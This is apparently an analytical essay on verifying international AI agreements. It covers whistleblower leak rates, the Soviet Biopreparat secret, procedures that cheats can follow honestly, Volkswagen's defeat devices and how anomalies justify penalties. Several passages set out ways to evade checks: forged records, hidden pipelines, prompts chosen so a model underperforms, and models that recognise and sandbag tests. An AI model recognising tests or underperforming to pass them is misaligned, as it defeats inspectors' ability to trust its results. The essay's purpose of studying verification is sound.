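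Changes in group size matter for AI because a developer might start a project with 200 people and hand most of their work to AI systems a year later. With *q* at 0.05%, the three-year risk stays at 26%, because the 180 people who left can still talk. If they couldn't, it would be about 11%. Automation therefore protects a secret mainly by keeping people from learning it.

A harder problem is that Grimes could study only secrets that came out. If nine programmes like PRISM stayed secret for every one exposed, the chance of exposure over six years would be about 10%, and the leak rate would be six or seven times lower than Grimes's figure. But he also counted every employee of the National Security Agency as knowing about PRISM. If only a tenth of them did, the rate would be ten times higher. Grimes acknowledged the first bias and thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it. He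 may be right, but nobody knows how many such secrets have survived.

In his philosophical critique *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) argued that three such different cases cannot support a general rate. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their results in medical journals. Hagen also noted, following an earlier critic, that none of the three people who exposed these secrets had been a conspirator. Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst worked in or for the institutions concerned and came across the wrongdoing there. This counts against Grimes's model but is encouraging for inspectors, because potential witnesses include colleagues whom nobody asked to keep the secret, and false records give those colleagues more evidence to find.

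The model also assumes that people leak independently of one another. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) makes this assumption explicit. But members of a secret project usually have the same employer, the same security officers and much the same reasons to be afraid. Suppose there is a 50% chance that vetting and fear keep everyone silent, and that otherwise each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year. The average is still 0.05%. For 200 people over three years, the chance of exposure is 23%, compared with 26% in the independent model. For 2,000 people, it is 50% rather than 95%, and adding more people cannot raise it. To raise it further, the procedure would have to weaken the fear or loyalty that keeps everyone quiet.

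### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most important test of how long a state can keep such a secret. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned these weapons but provided for no inspections. At about the same time it began greatly expanding its own programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. *Biohazard*, by its former deputy head, Alibek, describes a network of more than forty sites. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, estimates that the whole Soviet programme, including its military laboratories, employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak.

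Managers told most of these people only part of the truth. They told the public and ordinary employees that an institute did civilian research, and told staff with more access that it worked on defence against biological weapons. Only a small group officially learned that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virology institute in Siberia, that group was about 30 of the 4,200 staff. The KGB had two departments in every institute. *Pravda* reported that the convention had come into force but did not print the articles setting out what it banned, and some Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about it.

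In 1979 anthrax killed 68 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a Soviet military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence services suspected a weapons accident, but outside experts were sceptical, as the British intelligence officer interviewed in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* recalls. By the mid-1980s Davis and his colleagues firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a large secret programme. They knew its outline but lacked details about the weapons.

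An insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, supplied them. According to Wright's obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), the defence ministry offered him his own laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited budget and 400 scientists, and he understood its purpose only once it was running. He said that for a long time he did not know the work broke a treaty, and that he repeatedly tried to move some of it to civilian uses. In October 1989 he travelled abroad for a scientific conference and defected to Britain. He told his debriefers about a national network developing genetically engineered germs, including deadlier strains of plague, and about research on spreading them from cruise missiles.

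Western governments moved slowly. According to Wright, officials were cautious about the account at first because they knew little about Pasechnik. President George Bush met Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Malta that December but did not raise the subject. The British and American ambassadors delivered a protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990, more than six months after the defection. Their governments asked to settle the matter in private, partly because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev.

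*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) shows from Kremlin papers that Soviet leaders chose to go on lying. On 1 August 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the country had no biological weapons, reading from talking points officials had drafted in the preceding days. A British and American team first visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, fifteen months after Pasechnik defected. Staff had cleaned the buildings and rehearsed cover stories. When Davis asked about dents in the steel door of a test chamber, his hosts told him that workmen had hammered the door into place. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Alibek left for the United States the same year and confirmed Pasechnik's account. The British press first named Pasechnik in January 1993, in The Spectator (1993).

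Sceptics who doubt that insiders will report cheating can point out that thousands of people kept this secret for some sixteen years, and that the programme survived its first major defector. They can also doubt that a specific false statement will prompt officials to speak up. When Biopreparat's deputy head brought the draft reply to the 1990 protest to the Foreign Ministry, a deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, said he knew that none of it was true, but he did not tell the British or the Americans.

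Defenders of verification can answer that one well-placed scientist, Pasechnik, supplied what years of espionage had not. He did so with very little help from the convention. No inspector visited his institute before he defected, he had no official channel for reporting what he knew, and for years he did not even know the rule his employer was breaking. An AI agreement could change all of this, so Biopreparat is weaker evidence about how well a state could keep a secret under verification procedures than about how well it can do so without them.

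It also shows how little we can learn about *q* from a single case. One exposure in sixteen years among 30,000 people is a rate of about 2 in a million per person per year, half of Grimes's lowest estimate. But if the share of staff who officially knew was the same everywhere as at Vector, only about 200 people officially knew, and the rate is roughly 300 in a million, above his highest estimate. Many other scientists guessed what the work was for, and one senior figure in the programme later said that only a child could have failed to understand it. The true rate is therefore probably somewhere in between.

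### Open and closed societies

All three secrets Grimes studied were American, so his rates come from a country with independent courts, a free press and citizens who can leave freely. Insiders in a closed society risk more and have fewer people to tell. They can still be in danger after the government that ordered the secret has fallen. In 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, revealed that his country had developed a new class of nerve agents. *Post Soviet Sakharovs*, an article about the affair, describes how the Russian government acted in March 1993 to make his revelations a crime. The American biologist Joshua Lederberg observed that if the prosecution went ahead, people would have to conclude that Mirzayanov had told the truth. Punishing a leaker may therefore confirm the leak, though this does little to help the leaker.

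Russian law still makes it a crime to reveal information about the Soviet biological programme, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. By 2012, the official Russian position was once again that the offensive programme had never existed.

This creates an imbalance in an agreement between the United States and China. Suppose *q* is 0.05% for American staff and 0.005% for Chinese staff. Over three years, adding 50 record-handlers to a secret project of 200 people would raise the chance of exposure by about 5 percentage points for an American project, but only 0.7 for a Chinese one. The procedure would burden both sides about equally, but China would learn more from it. American negotiators would have good reason to ask in return for stronger technical checks,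 or for interview terms that are safer for Chinese staff.

The contrast is easy to overstate. PRISM stayed secret for six years in an open society, and Hagen argues that intelligence agency employees expose few of their agencies' covert operations, partly because each employee knows only a fragment. Chinese AI researchers also have much more contact with foreigners than Soviet microbiologists had. A government could stop staff on a secret project from travelling, but foreign colleagues might notice their absence from conferences.

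### Making it easier to speak

*Suspicious conspiracy theories*, a philosophical article, quotes Charles Pigden's definition of a "defectible" conspiracy as one whose members would lose little and gain a lot by leaving. Most proposals for whistleblowers in AI agreements try to reduce the loss or increase the gain.

Financial rewards already work in securities law. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could easily copy this for companies, since they can pay fines. A state that breaks an agreement is unlikely to pay one, so the parties would have to fund rewards in advance. Large rewards also attract false reports, which would raise the chance of accusing an honest party. Definite records help here too, because inspectors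 can check a claim about a named log entry faster than a general claim of suspicious activity.

Money is of little use to a whistleblower who is in prison or whose children the security service can reach, so Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum would be most valuable in closed societies, but the whistleblower has to get out first. Pasechnik could defect because his superiors let him attend a conference. A government with something to hide can also keep families at home when scientists travel.

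Meetings with inspectors could protect people who stay. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes regular in-person contact between employees and inspectors, to make it harder for a state to suppress whistleblowers. If inspectors speak to everyone, or to people chosen by lottery, a meeting does not single anyone out. The same work suggests letting employees see, in confidence, some of the claims their employer has made to inspectors. This is important for deterrence because an engineer can recognise a false statement only if they see it. If a developer hides its declarations from most employees, fewer people have to lie knowingly.

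Interviews can also expose people who do not mean to reveal anything. Employees who have agreed on a story may contradict each other about details they did not rehearse. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that an interviewee's own government might oversee the interview to guard against misconduct by inspectors, but a frightened witness will say little in front of an official from home.

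Holding interviews abroad would solve that problem. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to question people outside the country, without Iraqi officials present, and to help their families travel with them. The inspectors left in March 2003 without holding any interviews abroad. Hussein Kamel had talked freely in Jordan in 1995, but he had left Iraq on his own initiative.

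Other ideas would make it harder to recruit people for a covert project. Inspectors could run sting operations, in which someone pretends to be hiring for such a project and reports whoever accepts. Catching people may matter less than deterring real recruiters, who can no longer be sure that a candidate won't report the offer as a suspected trap. Scher also proposes that national leaders publicly declare it a serious offence to join a covert AI project, even under orders. He cites a precedent from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. A dishonest leader would lose little at first by making such a declaration, but it would give every subordinate a reason to doubt a later secret order.

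Experts disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge both likely to be effective and note that they could test many kinds of claim. Scher and colleagues rely on both in their draft treaty to enforce limits on research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Grimes's figures and the Soviet case don't justify more confidence than that. The main advantage of these programmes over technical checks is that parties could start them almost at once.

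### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Some domestic laws already connect procedures with whistleblowing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids the largest developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. It also bars developers from punishing certain employees who report violations of the law. If a company claims to have run a test that it skipped, an employee who knows this can report it as a violation, even if the test would have been useless. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

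The Californian protections have gaps that would matter in an international agreement. They cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A technician who notices missing chips, or an accountant who sees payments for an unknown building, would have to rely on more general laws. The law protects reports to state and federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, which helps if a company deceives its government but much less if the government ordered the violation. An employee who gave documents to foreign inspectors instead might break laws on state secrets, so each party to an agreement would have to change its laws to make such reports legal.

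Internal channels alone are weak protection. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about its forensic methods between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored the letters.

Staff at AI companies have been willing to speak out, at least about general dangers. In May 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition. One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign even though, he said, the shares made up most of his family's wealth. The following month he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns about risk. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The group argued that ordinary whistleblower protections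 were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the group were not yet regulated. An agreement that prescribed procedures would partly address this problem, because staff could report violations of those procedures.

By the time of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026, public criticism from inside the industry had become much more common, which is some evidence that *q* is higher among AI researchers than in Grimes's cases. But these critics were stating opinions in open societies, and most of them risked no more than their jobs or money. A cheat would also choose discreet staff, and would be unlikely to hire people who had signed open letters.

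### When AI does the research

The leak model depends on people who know something they could leak, and AI systems are taking over much of their work. In the invented example, cutting the project from 200 people to 20 lowers the chance of exposure from 26% to 3%. If AI systems also forge the records, the project doesn't need the 50 extra record-handlers, so the procedure adds no witnesses. Inspectors used to be able to treat a small staff on a large project as suspicious, but they no longer can if honest developers automate too.

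According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, humans will probably remain as leaders, overseers of AI systems, and builders and maintenance staff at data centres. Leaders have the most to lose from exposure. Technicians may have little to lose, but they may not know that anything is wrong, since replacing a faulty chip is the same job in a legal data centre as in an illegal one. If every large data centre had to display a registration number that anyone could look up, a technician at a secret site would see either no number or a false one. The cheat would then have to tell its technicians the secret or hope that none of them checked.

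*Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work so that they refuse to help with violations and report them. A cheat could remove this behaviour, but would need someone to do it, and that person could report the removal. This protection would disappear if another AI system could remove the behaviour on a single leader's instructions. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems intensively also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, although inspectors can monitor only the systems they know about.

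Negotiators could keep human witnesses in the process, for example by requiring several named employees to watch each test and sign the result. Every honest developer would then pay people to do work that machines could do faster. A developer that falsified its declared tests would again face some of the risk of someone talking, which automation removes. Witnesses would help much less against a hidden pipeline, where 20 people and many AI systems could work without ever meeting them.

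## When a cheat can follow the procedure and still cheat

A cheat uses forged records, hidden pipelines and silent accomplices because honest compliance would expose the cheating. But some procedures can be followed honestly without exposing it. Suppose the agreement forbids training a model that can automate AI research, and a developer plans to do so anyway. Before the run, it gives its latest model the biology test, logs the true score and lets inspectors read everything. It then trains the forbidden model in the data centre they have just visited. The developer has falsified nothing, and the staff who ran the test have nothing to report. If inspectors also account for chip use, they may catch the run, but then the accounting deters the cheat and the biology test adds nothing.

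In the notation used earlier, this cheat bears the same compliance cost *C* and faces the same false-alarm risk *p_h* as an honest party. Complying is worth *V* − *C* − *p_h* × *F*, and cheating is worth *G* more. Cheating is therefore the better choice whenever *G* is above zero, and a heavier penalty changes nothing because it lowers the value of both options equally. This objection weakens the deterrence argument more than doubts about a state's budget or its citizens' loyalty do, since it applies even to a poor and clumsy cheat.

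### Irrelevant, hollow and revealing procedures

How far the objection applies depends on how the procedure relates to the cheat's aim. A procedure is irrelevant to a forbidden aim if following it honestly neither obstructs nor exposes that aim, as with the biology test in the example above. It is hollow if it bears on the aim but a party can satisfy its wording without serving its purpose. It is revealing if following it honestly means disclosing something the cheat has to hide.

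If the agreement fixes the questions but leaves the prompts to the developer, the developer can follow the biology test's procedure and still conceal that its model could help someone make a weapon. Instead of forging records, it can look for an instruction that makes the model answer badly, such as a strict length limit, so that the model really does score 12% rather than 38%. All six records are then genuine, and digests submitted in advance only confirm them. The developer still has a secret to keep, because an employee has to choose the prompt for its effect. But that employee could report only the motive, and the developer could defend the prompt as a reasonable choice.

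A developer can also comply with a size threshold and still defeat its purpose. The imagined agreement covers runs that use 10,000 H100-equivalents for a month. A developer could use 9,000 for a month, stop, and begin a new run that continues from the resulting model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several ways around the computing thresholds in existing rules, including this kind of further training, spreading a run across reporting boundaries, and distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs.

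Requiring developers to report the code, data and expected computing for every large training run is a revealing procedure, because a truthful report would expose a forbidden run. A developer planning such a run must disclose it and expect a refusal, falsify the report, or train somewhere else.

| Procedure | AI example | Cheapest way to cheat | What the cheat has to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A biology test, when the aim is a model that automates AI research | Run the test honestly | Nothing about the test |
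| Hollow | A biology test with prompts left to the developer, when the aim is to conceal what a model can do | Choose weak prompts | Why it chose them |
| Revealing | A report of code, data and computing before each large run | Forge the report or run a hidden pipeline | The run itself |

In the invented figures from earlier, forging records carried a burden of 0.83, and an undeclared data centre 0.884. A cheat that follows an irrelevant procedure bears only the risk of a false alarm, 0.06 × 1.46, or about 0.09. Suppose that getting round a hollow procedure carries a burden of 0.02 plus a 10% chance of a penalty, for a total of about 0.17. Honest parties already bear 0.09, so the extra burden of cheating is about 0.08, far below the gain of 0.35. With that route open, nobody would accept a burden of 0.83 to forge records, so making them harder to forge would not deter cheating any further.

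Under a revealing procedure, a developer that truthfully reports a forbidden run might be penalized nine times in ten, a burden of 1.31. Forgery is now the least burdensome way to cheat, but its extra burden of 0.74 exceeds the gain, so the developer complies.

### When an unproven procedure deters

An unproven procedure deters forbidden development only if inspectors could tell truthful records of that development from truthful records of permitted work. This condition doesn't depend on whether the procedure makes any model safer, so the deterrence argument still holds, but for fewer procedures than its premises suggest. The useful ones force parties to disclose how they use computing power, how they train their models or what their staff are doing.

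Computing use is the most practical of these to disclose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that inspectors can account for AI chips less intrusively than for electricity, which has many other uses, or for data and algorithms, which take up very little physical space. But chip-hours alone don't show what a run is for. Training code and data help show this, as do staff records, because a researcher who has moved to a secret project must appear to be working on something else.

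Disclosure also has to reach someone who understands it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes false declarations from ones that are "honest but still non-compliant". A developer might openly declare training data that contains forbidden biological sequences and hope that nobody notices. If inspectors only file such declarations, the developer can tell the truth and still cheat without risk.

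An honest company may also refuse to show its training code, because a competitor could copy it, and outsiders can't tell its refusal from a cheat's. The disclosures that would deter cheating most are often the ones that honest developers most dislike making. The procedures that negotiators agree on most easily may be popular because they reveal so little.

### A questionnaire and a register of training runs

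The G7 countries already have a fixed, voluntary questionnaire for AI developers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched it in February 2025 as part of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, and 19 organisations answered in the first round, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists risk identification, information security, governance and safety research among the subjects covered. The OECD publishes the answers, and its next review will use those that arrived by 1 September 2026, according to its page *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

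If an agreement made this questionnaire compulsory, a developer with a forbidden project could answer nearly all of it truthfully. It may well have a risk committee, good information security and a safety research team, and it could describe those and leave out the project. Brookings, an American research institute, reviewed the first round and found that the flexible format encouraged a variety of organisations to take part but made their answers hard to compare. It also recommended stronger verification, but that would do little to deter cheating because the answers could all be true. The questionnaire's designers wanted transparency and were not trying to catch cheats, and the framework may well serve that purpose.

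A cheat asked "Are you conducting any undeclared training?" would have to lie, which gives insiders a definite falsehood to report. But that lie takes only one word, whereas a breakdown of every chip-hour by training run would be much harder to falsify, even on the same form.

Advance registration of training runs comes much closer to meeting the condition. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and parties would have to report any run above 10²² before it starts, with all its code and data and an estimate of the computing it will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body would approve in advance a set of small changes the developer could make along the way, and it could ask for copies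 of the model during training.

Suppose a party wants a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft allows in an unregistered cluster, would need about a week for 10²² operations and so about 19 years for the whole run. If the party used declared chips and registered a permitted run of 10²³ operations, it would have to explain away 99% of the chip time. It could also try to train one model over a thousand or more runs, each just under the reporting threshold. To prevent that, the threshold would have to count all the computing that had gone into a model, including earlier runs. The register makes cheating harder in each of these cases, and it makes an unregistered run difficult to excuse as an oversight.

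Registration is already a common idea. Four of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require an authority's approval before training. But a register makes cheating harder only if inspectors can check it against something. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that developers accurately report the computing they use for training or disclose every relevant run. Without chip accounting, a developer could leave a forbidden run off the register almost as easily as it could give a false answer on a questionnaire.

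Registration also works poorly when the same run serves both a permitted and a forbidden purpose. A developer might truthfully register a model for writing software, and the model might turn out to be good at AI research. Scher notes that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. Negotiators can reduce the problem by basing bans on things that inspectors can measure in advance, such as the size of a run, instead of on purposes or abilities.

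### Volkswagen

For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed an official emissions test without meeting the standard it was meant to enforce. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had cut the permitted emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, by more than 90% for cars from the 2007 model year on, according to Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*. Volkswagen's engineers began designing an engine for the American market in 2006. They concluded that they could not meet the new limit with a car that enough people would buy, so they wrote software to cheat on the test, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* recounts.

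In the official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the schedule and turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Cars with such software passed the test in every model year from 2009 to 2016.

The laboratory results were genuine, so comparing one test record with another would not have exposed the fraud. Carmakers also had to test cars after selling them, and the EPA tested a few dozen a year itself. Neither programme found a problem. The European system, which relied more on government testing before sale, did not uncover the cheating either.

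Cheating did cause Volkswagen some problems. In 2012 parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that running in test mode was straining them. Two years later the company changed the software so that cars started in road mode and used the angle of the steering wheel to help recognise a test. It told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement. These problems were minor for a company selling cars that it could not otherwise have sold.

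The discovery came from a study with a different purpose. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, says it wanted to show European governments whether diesel cars could be clean on the road. It asked for proposals in November 2012, and a team at West Virginia University tested three cars the following spring, according to a timeline from the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019). The contract was worth about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

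Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* reported that one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, met the limit on most routes. One of the Volkswagens also averaged six times the limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Both Volkswagens emitted about half the limit or less on the official test in the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

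For more than 18 months, Volkswagen gave regulators data and explanations that pointed to innocent technical faults. It offered a voluntary recall in December 2014. On 3 September 2015 its engineers admitted to the California regulator that the cars contained a "defeat device", and the EPA formally accused the company 15 days later, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. About 590,000 cars in the United States had this software, and reportedly 11 million did worldwide.

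In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in American penalties, in addition to $15.7 billion in settlements the previous year. By May 2025 it had paid more than €33 billion in fines and compensation, according to Euronews (2025). That month a German court convicted four former managers and sentenced two of them to prison, the broadcaster DW reported. In November 2026 a fraud trial was starting over, according to Autohaus' *VW-Dieselskandal*.

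Because the test was public and predictable, Volkswagen knew when its cars had to keep emissions low. An AI developer could exploit a fixed test in the same way, perhaps with fewer accomplices. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the test, which left code and witnesses. AI models have learned to recognise tests without anyone setting out to teach them, so a developer could benefit by choosing not to investigate whether its model does this.

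The road measurements succeeded because Volkswagen controlled neither the instruments nor the route. The official test still helped, since the laboratory results showed that the emissions equipment worked, so a broken part was unlikely to explain the road results. But researchers could test the cars only because Volkswagen sold them to the public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that checks on public AI products would miss violations involving models that a developer keeps to itself. Luck also played a large part in the discovery, as the study covered just three cars and nobody had designed it to catch a cheat.

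### False reassurance

A weak procedure can do worse than fail to deter. If governments see a developer pass every check, they may spend less on intelligence, and independent researchers may turn to other companies. Let *d₀* be the chance that outsiders would discover a violation without the procedure, *d₁* the lower chance once they relax, and *r* the chance that the procedure itself exposes the violation. If the two sources of discovery are independent, the total chance with the procedure is

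1 − (1 − *d₁*) × (1 − *r*).

Suppose outsiders would have found the violation 40% of the time, but the procedure reassures them and their chance falls to 30%. If the procedure has a 10% chance of exposing the violation, the total chance of detection is 37%, so cheating has become safer. The procedure would need to expose more than about 14% of violations to make up for the lost vigilance. An irrelevant procedure exposes none, so any relaxation it causes makes cheating safer.

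The American car rules could produce this effect directly. According to Yacobucci, the EPA chose cars for its own tests partly from the results of its certification process and of the carmakers' tests, so a car rigged to pass those tests would have seemed less in need of further scrutiny. The EPA also chose some cars at random and followed up consumer complaints, and there is no record of how many more Volkswagens it would have tested if they had not been rigged. The agency already knew of the method, having repeatedly caught manufacturers using defeat devices since the 1970s and accused Volkswagen of it in 1973.

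Proposals for verifying AI agreements may lead to a similar mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten found that they focus more on preventing violations at monitored sites than on hidden chips or how parties acquire new ones. A government that receives clean reports from its rival's declared data centres could conclude that the rival is complying, even though the reports don't cover undeclared ones.

An agreement can explicitly protect outside scrutiny. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I, signed in 1972, to New START authorised each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and similar means, and forbade interference with them. The draft by Scher and colleagues likewise has the United States and China run their own verification in parallel with the shared effort. It would also help if inspectors reported only what they had checked, because a government has less reason to relax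 if it hears that "the developer ran the agreed tests" than if it hears that "the developer passed its safety inspection".

### Surprise and variation

Defenders of procedural verification can reply that a test that is easy to cheat can be made harder to cheat. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told carmakers that it might require additional tests to look for defeat devices. A later settlement required Volkswagen to test its cars with the same type of portable equipment that researchers had used to uncover its cheating. AI inspectors could similarly draw questions from a secret bank, write their own prompts and choose on the day which version of a model to test. Confidential computing could let them run these tests without showing the developer the questions or copying the model.

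Suppose a developer has prepared its model to underperform on a share *k* of the possible test variants, and any other variant would expose the difference. If inspectors choose *m* variants at random, the developer gets away with it with probability

*k*^*m*.

With *k* at 90% and 20 variants, the developer would get through about 12% of the time, so variation makes a hollow test much harder to cheat. But a model that can recognise tests in general might cover 99.9% of the variants, and the developer would then get through 98% of the time. New questions help little if they still look like test questions. The closest equivalent to driving on the road would be to measure the model on ordinary work, for example by replaying a random sample of real users' requests, but this works only for models with users.

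Variation also produces false alarms. On the hilly rural route, the BMW exceeded the limit about tenfold, although it did well elsewhere. Yacobucci noted in September 2015 that regulators had accused only Volkswagen of using defeat devices. An inspector who tested only on that route would have had grounds to suspect BMW. In an AI agreement, unusual prompts will sometimes draw bad answers from an honest developer's model, so *p_h* rises along with *p_c*. Inspectors can limit false alarms by treating one odd result as a reason for more tests, but this slows their response.

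Surprise helps only if the procedure can reveal the violation. With short notice, a developer has less time to make its chip-use log agree with a false registration. But a developer secretly training a model to automate AI research would still honestly pass a biology test, even if the test were new and unannounced.

States also need the political will to use a right to surprise inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice challenge inspections of any facility in any member state, with no right of refusal, but no state has ever requested one, according to Scher. Permanent inspectors avoid this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed them at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Permanent inspectors at an AI data centre could pick a model and a test on any day without accusing anyone, but they could choose only from the models and chips that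 the developer had declared.

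## From an anomaly to a penalty

Inspectors' findings deter cheating only if other parties believe the evidence and act on it. If governments explain a discrepancy away, or decide that imposing a penalty would harm them too much, *p_c* stays low however good the inspectors are.

### How much an anomaly proves

Suppose 5% of the developers under an agreement are cheating. Inspectors compare each developer's chip-use log with its electricity records and find an unexplained gap at 60% of the cheaters. They also find one at 10% of the honest developers, where a meter has failed or someone has entered a job twice. Out of 1,000 developers, 30 of the 50 cheaters and 95 of the 950 honest developers show a gap. The probability that a developer with a gap is cheating is therefore 30 in 125, or 24%.

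A second anomaly, such as training code that differs from the registered version, raises suspicion much further. If it occurs at the same rates and independently of the first, 18 of the 30 cheats show it too, but on average only 9.5 of the 95 honest developers. The probability of cheating is then 65%. Each anomaly multiplies the odds of cheating by

P(anomaly if cheating) ÷ P(anomaly if honest),

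which is 6 here. The odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 6 to 19, then 36 to 19. A third anomaly would bring them to 216 to 19, or 92%.

A government considering a penalty has to weigh the good it does if the developer is guilty against the harm it does if the developer is innocent. If the harm is *k* times the good, a penalty makes sense only when suspicion exceeds *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). With *k* at 3, the threshold is 75%, so the government would wait for a third anomaly. That protects honest developers but lets most cheats go. The last column of the table below is the difference between *p_c* and *p_h* multiplied by 1.46, the invented penalty from the earlier example.

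| Rule for a penalty | Suspicion | Cheats penalised (*p_c*) | Honest parties penalised (*p_h*) | Deterrent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check, one anomaly | 24% | 60% | 10% | 0.73 |
| Two checks, two anomalies | 65% | 36% | 1% | 0.51 |
| Three checks, three anomalies | 92% | 22% | 0.1% | 0.31 |

With the other figures from that example, cheating is unattractive only if the deterrent effect exceeds 0.45. If a government insists on three anomalies out of three, cheating becomes worthwhile again.

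More checks would solve this problem if they were independent. If inspectors ran six checks and penalised any developer with at least four anomalies, they would penalise 54% of cheats and about 0.1% of honest developers. Suspicion would be at least 93% in every case, and the deterrent effect would be 0.79. This is a good reason to include several unrelated procedures in an agreement, even if none of them makes AI safer.

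### Careless records and doubtful accusers

Anomalies often share a cause, and the most common one is probably carelessness. Suppose that one honest developer in ten keeps poor records and shows each of two anomalies 55% of the time, while the rest show each only 5% of the time. On average, honest developers still show each anomaly 10% of the time. But the careless ones tend to show both, so 3.25% of honest developers show both, instead of the 1% expected if the anomalies were independent. Two anomalies then raise suspicion to only 37%.

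Inspectors could judge anomalies better if they knew how carefully a developer normally keeps records. Two anomalies would raise the estimated probability of cheating from 5% to 88% for a careful developer, but only to 6% for a careless one. A developer that plans to cheat therefore has good reason to keep bad records from the start. An agreement can counter this, and make every other anomaly more informative, by requiring orderly records and setting a small penalty for disorder, whatever its cause.

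Inspectors also have to count the checks that found nothing. If they ran five checks and two showed an anomaly, suspicion is 14%. An accuser who mentioned only the two anomalies would make it look like 65%.

Even with complete evidence, governments will disagree if they started from different opinions. After two independent anomalies, a rival that had put the chance of cheating at 20% would raise its estimate to 90%, while an ally of the accused that had put it at 1% would reach only 27%. Distrust of the accuser weakens the evidence further. If other governments think the accuser would invent a first anomaly 20% of the time when there was none, its report raises their estimate from 5% to 11%, compared with 24% if they trusted it.

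Arms control offers several examples of such distrust. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes how the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, the "Yellow Rain" affair. The administration failed to win support for the charge, and many allies concluded that they could not trust American evidence. The Clinton administration later failed to persuade critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was involved in weapons work. Roberts adds that allies may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in a punishment. Records that any party can recheck, such as a file digest lodged in advance, help with distrust because nobody has to take the accuser's word, but they do nothing about allies' reluctance to punish.

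### Turning suspicion into a clear breach

If inspectors discover that 10,000 chips ran an unidentified job for a month, the developer can say that it was permitted research, and the inspectors would have to prove otherwise. But if the agreement requires developers to register every run of that size, inspectors can prove a breach without knowing what the run was for. They need to show only that it happened and wasn't registered.

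Scher makes a similar argument about registering research plans in advance. He thinks registration would mainly stop people from doing forbidden research by accident, but may also make violations harder to excuse. If forbidden research goes ahead, either the authorities misclassified a plan they had seen, or someone avoided registration, which Scher calls "itself a flagrant violation".

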